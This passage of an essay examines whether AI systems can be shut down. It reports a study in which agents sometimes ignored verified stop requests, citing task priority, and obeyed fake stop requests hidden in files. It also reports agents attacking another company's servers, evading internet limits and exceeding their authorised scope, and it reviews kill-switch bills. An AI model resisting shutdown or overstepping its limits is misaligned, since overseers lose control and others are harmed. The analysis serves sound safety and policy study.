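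Thorstad's framing of the third step also has a gap. He asks whether an agent would resist when its actions would lead to catastrophe, and he imagines people warning it emphatically. But the agent and the people asking it to stop may not know that its actions would lead to catastrophe. The people might stop it because of an odd entry in a log. If the agent treats the request as an ordinary interruption, how it behaves in ordinary jobs is the relevant evidence after all.

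### Seven models and a request to stop

More recently, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested how AI agents respond to requests to stop (*ShutdownMod*, 2026). They took records of agents doing software work, inserted a request to stop at some point, and recorded what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests across seven models, using two standard sets of programming tasks and recorded sessions with real developers.

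The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on the first set of tasks, 3.6 percent on the second and 1.4 percent in the developer sessions. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set. If an operator sent a request to stop to 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in July, about four would keep working at a rate of 0.3 percent and about 140 at 11.7 percent. Qwen is an open-weight model, so its publisher can't switch off other people's copies.

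Some of this looks like confusion or caution. On the second set of tasks, the most common reason models gave for not stopping was that the request seemed suspicious, and few of those models used the signature check. When one model was warned that its budget had nearly run out and was ordered to stop, it took this as a reason to hurry up and finish. But confusion about who was asking can't explain every case, because 61 percent of the failures in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the model's explanation was that the task took priority, although a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

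In a smaller run without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on the second set rose from 0 to 23 percent, and Qwen's from 11.7 to 47.5 percent. Some caution about unsigned requests is sensible, because people other than the operator can write them. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake requests in files that the agents had to read, again without a signature check. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none and Fable 5 for one. If a company trained its agents to obey every request to stop, anyone who could edit a file the agents read could halt their work.

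These rates measure how often a model declines to stop when someone asks it to, not how often it could defeat a switch. The provider of a hosted model can cut it off without its agreement, and the tests gave the models no opportunity to tamper with anything. The tests would also have given a perfect score to an agent that avoided being switched off by persuading its operator never to ask. They covered only goals that people had given the models in their instructions, and a goal that a model had picked up by accident in training might produce more resistance.

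Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and judges found the two sets of programming tasks easy to recognise as tests. The judges scored the developer sessions about the same as real use, so the 1.4 percent figure from those sessions is a better guide to ordinary behaviour.

### What should change each side's mind

The evidence is against the idea that AI systems fight to stay alive. Most models stop when clearly asked to, and those that don't usually seem to be trying to finish a job. The coffee argument predicts this kind of failure, though, and it doesn't assume that the system wants to live. The failures also seem more worrying when an agent has more ways to affect its own off switch.

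Thorstad's case is strong against people who claim to know that a dangerous AI system would resist being switched off. It gives less support to the claim that we can always pull the plug, because a gap in an argument for resistance doesn't show that the system would comply. His case also concerns existential catastrophe, and an agent can do a great deal of damage short of that. OpenAI's agents did damage without anyone ordering them to stop, so the incident doesn't show how they would have responded to an order.

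The sceptics should change their minds if a model that believes its work is real confirms that a shutdown request is genuine, understands that carrying on would do serious harm, and still acts to stay on. A single case might be a fault in one model, but the behaviour would be much harder to dismiss if more capable models showed it more often, or if plain instructions stopped preventing it.

People who expect resistance should change their minds if several generations of increasingly capable models had real opportunities to interfere with their off switches and almost never took them. The models would need goals from their training as well as from their instructions, and the tests would have to be hard to recognise. Good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence, since a system that intended to resist would have reason to behave well until it could succeed. Biyani and colleagues suggest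 two of the experiments still needed: putting the shutdown mechanism within the agent's reach, and running their test on models deliberately trained to have bad goals.

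## Whether people would switch it off, and who decides

An AI agent that always stops when its operators ask will keep running if nobody asks. The operators might not ask because they need its work, or because they would lose customers to a competitor's agent. The control reply assumes that people will decide to stop a dangerous system, and writers doubted this long before anyone had built an AI.

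### Living without the machine

In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, a professor writes a treatise that turns his country against its machines. He thinks that if people suddenly lost every machine, including their knives and clothes, and forgot how to make more, humanity would be extinct within six weeks. The machines don't need to rebel, because people already depend on them. Miners and stokers spend their lives fuelling them because everyone would suffer if the work stopped. But the professor thinks people can still act, and he wants them to destroy every machine they can manage without. The Erewhonians scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years, and the civil war over this reportedly halves the population.

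In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted a more pessimistic version by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. In Kaczynski's version, people let machines make more and more of their decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complicated for any person to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning. Much like the Erewhonian professor, Joy proposed giving up some lines of research before anyone came to rely on the results.

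Kaczynski's argument depends on people losing every other way of doing what the machines do. People won't necessarily lose those other ways just because the machines are better. Airlines use autopilots and still train pilots to land by hand.

Countries have also given up technologies that looked indispensable. In the 1980s, refrigerators and spray cans all over the world used CFCs, gases that destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut them, and later to phase them out. Hardly anyone had to go without a refrigerator, because manufacturers found other gases, though the manufacturers had to pay for new equipment. Some of the new gases turned out to warm the climate strongly, so governments later agreed to cut those too. Japan got more than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear reactors before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and by May 2012 it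 had none running. It burned more imported gas and oil, people used less power, and their bills went up.

Sri Lanka's ban on synthetic fertiliser went much worse. The government introduced it in spring 2021, when farmers had nowhere near enough compost and manure to use instead. The rice harvest fell by about a fifth in six months, and the government dropped the ban for the main crops before the end of the year.

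People could keep food cold without CFCs, but Sri Lankan farmers couldn't get the nitrogen they needed without synthetic fertilizer. So Kaczynski's argument seems to hold unless something else can do the machine's job in the time available.

An emergency stop leaves little time to arrange a replacement. Manufacturers had years to replace CFCs, but a hospital whose AI system goes wrong may have an hour. Suppose the system reads 1,000 scans a day and the hospital employs ten radiologists, who can each read 50 a day without it. If the system is off for ten days, the hospital will have 5,000 unread scans. If it had cut its staff to four because the system worked well, it would have 8,000. Keeping more radiologists would reduce the backlog, but the hospital would have to pay them even in years when nothing went wrong.

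*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes a run of outages in November that disrupted email, air travel and banking. The Trump administration said the outages were unrelated. The outages are good evidence that people depend on computers, but not that they depend on any one AI model. A bank that can switch to a different model in an afternoon doesn't depend on the first one in Kaczynski's sense.

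### The person at the button

Kaczynski wrote about what "people" could do, but a specific person or company has to give the order to switch a system off. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the seller or the customer's chief information officer should give it when a business uses software that contains an AI agent. Either could have reasons to wait.

In Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, software engineer Steve Newman explains why people might not switch one off. The person in charge usually works for the organisation that built the system, alongside friends whose shares will fall if it is shut down. A shutdown is certain to harm people who will complain, while the benefit to everybody else is avoiding an unknown chance of an unknown disaster. If the shutdown works, it looks like an overreaction because no disaster has happened.

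A system's maker can save money by leaving it on even when shutting it down would be better for society. Suppose engineers think there is a 5 percent chance that a system is about to do $500 billion of damage, and shutting it down would cost its maker $1 billion. The expected damage is $25 billion, so the system should be shut down. But if the maker would have to pay for only $10 billion of the damage, its expected loss from leaving the system on is $500 million, half the cost of shutting it down.

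Newman also thinks people put off such decisions until they have to make them in a panic. NASA's managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 despite warnings about the cold, and all the crew died. The mayor of New Orleans resisted ordering a full evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina, which was too late for more than 70,000 people to leave. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad because moving it would have delayed the mission. By the time a hurricane had clearly formed, it was too late to move the rocket.

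He chose all these cases because somebody waited too long. NASA had called off two earlier attempts to launch that same rocket, and airports close for snow every winter. But airports have rules for snow and a lot of practice. An AI company would be deciding for perhaps the first time, on evidence its own engineers disagreed about.

Newman's main example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had full legal power to do so. Employees and investors objected, partly because a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion was about to make some of the staff rich, and Altman returned within days. Newman concludes that a board could come under similar pressure to switch a dangerous AI system back on.

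One of Newman's readers argued the opposite, that people supported the board at first because they assumed Altman had done something bad, and turned against it only when no reason emerged. On this view, a shutdown would last if the board could explain it. The reader has a point, and Newman himself quotes the journalist Ezra Klein's view that the dispute wasn't about safety. But the evidence for switching off an AI system may be just a few odd log entries, which won't convince customers who suddenly can't run their payroll.

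Newman would give the decision to an independent body, probably in government. He compares it to the range safety officer who decides when to blow up a rocket that has gone off course. The officer has clear criteria and doesn't work for the rocket's owners. Newman also wants companies to rehearse shutdowns and to keep critical services from relying on any advanced AI. Even then, he thinks "we can always shut it down" is a very doubtful safety plan.

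### When a rival carries on

A firm that would willingly stop on its own may refuse if its competitor won't. Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 10. If both carry on or both stop, they get 5 each. If only one carries on, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each system left running also costs both firms 1 each in expected accident losses. The results are below, with Firm A's first.

| | Firm B stops | Firm B carries on |
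|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stops** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Firm A carries on** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

A gains 2 by carrying on, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So they both carry on and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had stopped. Morrow's fishing captains were in the same position.

But rivalry doesn't always have this effect. If each running system reduced each firm's payoff by 4 instead of 1, a firm that carried on alone would get 4, less than the 5 it would get if both stopped. If its rival carried on, it would get −3 by carrying on too and −2 by stopping. Both firms would then stop without any agreement. Stopping becomes the better choice once the reduction exceeds 3, which is what a firm gains from the market by carrying on. So a firm may well stop if the danger could ruin it, but carry on if the danger would mostly ruin other people, whose losses aren't in the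 table.

A government can change the payoffs in the table by penalising firms that carry on. With the original numbers, any penalty above 2 makes stopping the better choice for both firms. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. An AI treaty would be harder to enforce, since it may be difficult to tell from outside a data centre whether anyone has stopped training a model.

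Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the AI industry has an accelerator but no brake, according to Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). In September the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, and urged governments to agree on global rules. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) adds that President Trump had told the UN General Assembly the day before that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The companies' request fits the table, in which both firms would gain if somebody made them stop together.

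Trump found the request for regulation suspicious. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The leaders asking for it presumably don't expect it to bankrupt them. An established company can benefit from rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow, so a request for regulation doesn't prove that the danger is real or that it isn't.

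Governments have rivals too, and handing a president the switch doesn't remove his fear of falling behind China.

### Losing the power to insist

People who don't own an AI company can still demand that somebody switch off its systems. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that such demands could stop working, even if no AI system ever disobeys anyone. Their argument goes roughly like this:

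1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers.
2. AI will gradually be able to replace people in these roles.
3. Competition will push governments and companies to make the replacement.
4. So they will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them.

For example, suppose a government gets 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A month-long general strike costs it 5 percent of a year's revenue, so it has to take the strikers seriously. Now suppose AI companies have replaced most of the workers and pay most of the taxes, and only 6 percent of revenue comes from taxes on wages. The same strike costs 0.5 percent. If the strikers want the AI systems switched off, the government loses far more by agreeing than by waiting for them to give up.

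Switching the systems off might never be the obvious choice on any particular day. A treasury that replaces its clerks with automated systems saves money, and so does the next ministry to do the same. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, but it also leaves fewer people who could do the work if the systems were switched off, which is the problem Kaczynski raised.

The first premise is only partly true. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments court them because they vote. Norway is still democratic even though its government gets a great deal of money from oil. Many other oil states are not democratic, however, and Norway had a strong parliament before it found oil. This suggests that institutions can outlast a government's need for its people's work, at least if they are already strong when that need begins to fade.

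For now, voters clearly have some power over AI. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These results can't refute Kulveit and colleagues, who are making a forecast, but anyone who thinks people have already lost control has to explain them.

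### What developers stopped in 2026

AI companies stopped their own work several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused part of its training after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar pause. The Press Trust of India reported a wider pause at OpenAI in September, after an agent in training had got round limits on its internet access. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

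| What stopped | Who decided | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, after an order from the US Commerce Department | Just under three weeks, until 1 July |
| Part of OpenAI's training of its latest models | OpenAI | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic's riskier training tasks and outside cyber tests | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training tasks |
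| Other training, testing and tool use with OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | From September, until it was confident in new safeguards |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No new date in the report |

These cases count against the idea that rivalry makes stopping impossible. OpenAI paused its training even though no agreement bound Google or Meta to do the same. After July it had reason to fear that its own agents would attack again and that regulators and customers would blame it, so it may have expected to lose more by continuing than by pausing.

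OpenAI's stops and Anthropic's pause in training mainly delayed the companies' work. A delayed training run means a later product, and the company may lose customers to a competitor. No hospital or bank lost a service when OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, because none had ever had it, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale in September.

Claude Fable 5 is the exception, because customers were already using it. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

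This was a real shutdown of a commercial product, and customers bore some of the burden. But Anthropic had published its safety report on the model only on 9 June, so hardly anyone could have reorganised a business around it, and customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. None of the stops in 2026 tested what would happen if a government or company tried to withdraw a model that thousands of firms had relied on for three years, and it is hard to infer that from this case.

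### Laws that would require a switch

Lawmakers have proposed several rules about who must be able to stop an AI system, and the main ones differ a lot on who may order it stopped.

| Measure | Who must be able to stop the system | Who can decide to stop it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of "high-risk" systems must build in the means | The person overseeing the system | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 |
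| California's SB 1047 | Developers of the most expensive models | The developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that sell access to the largest systems | The company, or the Homeland Security secretary in an emergency | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers of advanced models sold in the United States | The developer | Introduced in both chambers, not passed |

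Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. The safe-state condition is sensible, because a surgical robot that freezes halfway through a cut could do more harm than one that finishes it. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mostly by their use. A system that sorts job applications is high-risk, for example, so the employer's staff must be able to stop it. A laboratory's tests on a model it hasn't released mostly fall outside the Act, so Article 14 wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's agents in July. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

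California's SB 1047 would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training an AI model to be able to shut down every copy under their control, whatever the model was used for. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to be able to shut their models down.

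The AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed of the American proposals. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the act would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. Their operators would have to be able to refuse new requests, block accounts, cut the system's computing power, disable individual abilities or shut everything down.

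The Homeland Security secretary could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Examples include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to court, but would have to obey in the meantime. It might also have to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the system, which would help with the problem of dependence.

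In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, supporters point out that no federal law requires developers to keep a working way to stop their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network compares kill switches to brakes, which he says are the reason cars go fast. He expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers that others can't. If he is right, many companies would build good switches without a law, but some might still skip the expense when the people at risk aren't their customers.

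Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes the opposing case in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He says OpenAI's system did what it was directed to do, but this leaves out the attack on another company, which nobody had asked for. His other objections are better. He doubts that officials could use the law fast enough to stop an intrusion, thinks they would be more likely to misuse it, and worries that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

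The bill's text supports him on speed. Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. If an official first heard of something like the Hugging Face attack after two weeks, the order could only stop whatever was left of it. The company could act sooner, and the requirement to have a working switch might do more good than the power to order its use.

The bill wouldn't have covered the July attack anyway, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. It also applies only to systems that companies offer to outsiders, and the research model wasn't one. Provoking bad behaviour in a sealed environment is a useful test and shouldn't bring in the government, but the bill could end the exception once agents break out of the test and into somebody else's servers.

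The German broadcaster DW notes that the law would still rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate. Homeland Security would have no access to their servers and could only impose fines, of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. That would ruin a company that takes in $500 million a year from a system, or about $1.4 million a day. For a company that takes in $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, the fine would be about 15 percent of its revenue from the system. It could pay and keep running the system, as Firm A would if the penalty were too small.

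Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is simpler. Anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. He defends the bill as imperfect but necessary in The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. Tom Kean Jr., also a Republican, introduced a House bill with the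 same name on 24 September.

Paul's question shows why the definition of "advanced" matters, and the thresholds in Lieu's bill are one way to answer it. Kennedy's bill has a different weakness, because it leaves the decision with the people who, on Newman's account, will be most reluctant to make it. That may still be better than giving the decision to an official who wants to punish a company for its politics. An independent regulator with published criteria would reduce both risks, if Congress could agree on one.

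A government without large AI companies of its own may see little point in an off switch. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the British government rejected calls for one in September. The reason quoted in the title is that systems built in America would overwhelm the country anyway. Britain can't switch off a data centre in Texas, but it could disconnect its own hospitals and power stations from a misbehaving system if it had prepared to do so.

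President Trump objects that the government already has the powers it needs. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took his remarks on 14 September to suggest that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI. The suspension of Fable 5 partly supports him, since an existing export law led to a shutdown within days. But the order concerned foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the model would have stayed on for Americans however dangerous it was. Lieu's office cites the same episode as a reason for a new law.

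At the end of September Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. A company that breaks a voluntary promise to stop faces no penalty beyond embarrassment, so the accord changes companies' incentives little.

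A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it also provides for outside audits, which might reveal a danger before an incident. As introduced, it would stop states from adding certain obligations. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu would reject a bill that bars states from going beyond federal standards.

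The midterms made a law more likely, but passing one would still be hard. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. They would normally need four Republican senators to get a bill past a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it and everyone voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. That support is possible, since Republicans introduced or co-sponsored every one of these federal bills.

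Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new members arrive. On 26 November it was still with the Homeland Security Committee. If it hasn't passed by 3 January, it will lapse, and he will have to introduce it again.

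## Using the three replies together

Defenders of a technology often give two or all three replies in one conversation. Someone who begins to doubt the off switch, for example, can still say that the technology does more good than harm, or that its users will be to blame for whatever goes wrong. Combining the replies can make the case stronger, but they aren't always consistent with each other.

### Credit and blame

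The reply that tools are neutral can't be combined with the balance reply, which weighs a technology's benefits against its harms. If DDT isn't to blame for dead birds because farmers chose to spray too much of it, then it also deserves no credit for the lives saved from malaria in India, because health workers chose to spray it there. That leaves neither harms nor benefits of DDT to weigh.

The defender has a good answer. She can say that credit and blame both go to people, and that the balance reply is only a tally of the good and harm they will do with the tool. A government deciding whether to allow DDT needs to know how many people will catch malaria and how many birds will die, regardless of who deserves the credit.

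But then she has to count the harms of misuse in full. Suppose good use of a tool brings benefits worth 100, misuse does 120 worth of harm and accidents do 10. The total is −30. If she leaves out misuse because the users are to blame for it, the total rises to 90, but she is still counting the benefits that good users produce. If she left those out as well, the total would be −10.

The neutrality reply is also hard to combine with the control reply. If a company sees a customer's AI agent break into a bank, can stop it within minutes, and does nothing, the company shares the blame. A better off switch therefore makes it harder for the company to blame only the customer.

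The balance and control replies can conflict when people come to depend on a technology. The hospital that cut its radiologists from ten to four would save six salaries, but the same cut would make a shutdown harder to cope with, so a salesman can't fairly promise the hospital both the full saving and an easy shutdown.

### Falling back and changing the subject

Suppose Martin is selling a town an AI agent to run its water pumps, and Ruth, a councillor, fears the agent could cut off the supply. He tells her it is just a tool and will do harm only if an operator gives it bad instructions. She reminds him that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

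"You're right, I can't promise that," Martin says. "It might do something nobody asked for. But even then, your engineers can disconnect it and run the pumps by hand. They tried it in a drill last month, and it took them ten minutes." *(Fair fallback.)*

Ruth asks who would disconnect it at three in the morning, when no engineers are on duty. "Think of the money you'll save," says Martin. "It'll cut your electricity bill by a fifth." *(Change of subject.)* She says that a lower bill won't help the hospital if the taps run dry. "Well, if nobody's on duty, that's hardly the software's fault," he says. *(Change of subject.)*

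In the fallback, Martin gives up his first claim and makes a second. If the second is true, the town could be safe even though the first was false, and Ruth can check it by asking the engineers about the drill. When he turns to the electricity bill, he neither answers her question nor admits that he can't. By the end he is blaming the operators again, although he has already agreed that the agent could do harm without bad instructions.

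The bill still matters, though. Martin could have admitted that the agent might cut off the water one night every ten years, at a cost of £200,000, and argued that saving £100,000 a year was worth that risk. The expected loss is only £20,000 a year, so he might well be right. That would have been another fair fallback, because he would have accepted the danger and counted it against the saving. If Ruth can't tell which he is doing, she can ask him which of his earlier claims he still stands by.

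### How safeguards combine

Martin could also say that neither safeguard has to be perfect. The operators will probably use the agent well, and if they don't, the engineers will probably be able to stop it. Only one of these safeguards has to work, so having both lowers the chance of failure, unlike the steps of a shutdown, where all five have to work and each one lowers the chance of success. If each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the other, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of cases.

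Now suppose that in 5 percent of cases a single cause defeats both, such as a flood that keeps all the trained staff at home. If the safeguards are independent the rest of the time, the chance that both fail is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \approx 0.06.$$

Nearly all of this risk comes from the flood. Even if training made each safeguard ten times as reliable on ordinary days, the risk would fall only to about 5 percent. The town would do better to find staff who live on the other side of the river.

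Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in July, when it ran internal tests without the usual safeguards, which made an attack more likely, and without the usual monitoring, which made a quick response less likely.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. If ten safety techniques each failed 10 percent of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail at once in only one in ten billion cases. If they always failed in the same cases, the risk would still be 10 percent, the same as with one technique. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems safe, mostly through training, and tentatively concluded that these share many of the conditions under which they fail. One such condition is that developers refuse to accept a less capable product for the sake of safety.

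This means that a less reliable safeguard can reduce risk more than a more reliable one. Suppose a company already has a safeguard that fails 10 percent of the time. Adding one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first does, would leave a 5 percent risk. Adding one that fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the first, would leave a 2 percent risk.

### Adding up the ways to survive

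Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), apply this kind of arithmetic to human survival. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean able to threaten humanity's survival. They count humanity as destroyed if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices, as well as if they die out. Over the next few thousand years, they think, people will survive if any one of these four things happens:

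- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity.

Oversight is a version of the control reply. The three philosophers estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of the four ways of avoiding it fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They work through several imaginary people's estimates of how likely each way is to succeed.

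| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's estimates and think the risk is significant, say at least 5 percent. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance must also give alignment and oversight together a 75 percent chance to bring the risk down to 5 percent.

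The estimates also show that the control reply can matter a great deal even if it is more likely to fail than to succeed. Without any oversight, the alignment fan would put the chance of destruction at 36 percent. A 40 percent chance that oversight works lowers this to 21.6 percent.

The philosophers are pessimistic about oversight lasting for thousands of years, because human overseers make mistakes and there is always some chance that a shutdown switch fails. If the chance of a fatal failure were 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance over 3,000 years would be

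$$1 - 0.9999^{3000} \approx 0.26.$$

But if engineers halved the yearly risk every century, the total risk would be only about 2 percent. The philosophers doubt that the risk would keep falling that steadily, because new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone has a safeguard against them. They also expect developers to give up some control in exchange for more power.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent is too low because the safeguards depend on one another. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half the possible methods of oversight depend on alignment, then when alignment fails, oversight's chance of success falls from 50 to 25 percent. That raises the chance of destruction from 6.25 to about 9.4 percent. Grossi adds that trying one safeguard can weaken another. If a ban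 slowed research but someone eventually built a powerful AI anyway, the methods for controlling it might be out of date.

He also shows that the moderate optimist's figure would drop to about 3.1 percent if there were an unknown fifth way to survive with a 50 percent chance of working. If there were four such unknown ways, it would drop to about 0.4 percent. Nobody knows how many there are, so he doubts that a single number means much. This is a problem for optimists too, because they can't call the risk small if nobody can estimate it.

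### When partial safety makes things worse

A failed ban could backfire, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that safety measures could do harm even when they work as intended. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so it would be kinder to let her fall now and break a few bones.

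Their argument about AI has the same structure.

1. An AI system will eventually fail badly enough to kill at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.
5. So we shouldn't add the safety measures.

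This threatens the control reply, because a switch that works on today's systems may encourage a company to build stronger systems that the switch can't stop. The philosophers don't object to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, since sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead people to make more dangerous ones. They present the conclusion as a puzzle and consider three lines of reply.

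Optimists deny the first premise and say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. The philosophers answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is very hard to achieve. Getting closer to it is like trying to hit an ever smaller part of a dartboard, whereas a powerful system can do damage without such precision.

Defenders of mitigation accept that a failure will happen but hope to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. The philosophers doubt that anyone could contain a large enough disaster, and nobody can bring back the dead. But they concede that handles fixed to the cliff might be a good idea, because the climber could use them both to climb and to slow her fall. An off switch that also works on stronger systems would be more like a handle than chalk.

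Holists look at the consequences as a whole instead of at the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, in that order, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but 2,000 fewer people die in total. Other holists argue that people would learn from a failure, or that AI's benefits would outweigh even a final catastrophe. The philosophers doubt that people could learn quickly enough and find the total benefits too speculative. They agree that cases like the village are complicated.

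The holists' point seems the crucial one, because the argument depends on what people do after a disaster. Suppose developers build up to five generations of AI, and a failure causes 1 unit of harm in the first generation, 10 in the second, and so on up to 10,000 in the fifth.

| Chance that each generation fails | Average harm if development ends at the first failure | Average harm if development continues regardless |
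|---|---|---|
| 50% | 391 | 5,556 |
| 10% | 738 | 1,111 |
| 1% | 107 | 111 |

If the first failure ends development, cutting the failure rate from 50 to 10 percent nearly doubles the average harm, because the early, minor failures that would have ended development become rarer. Cutting the rate to 1 percent makes people much safer. If developers carry on after every failure, more safety is always better.

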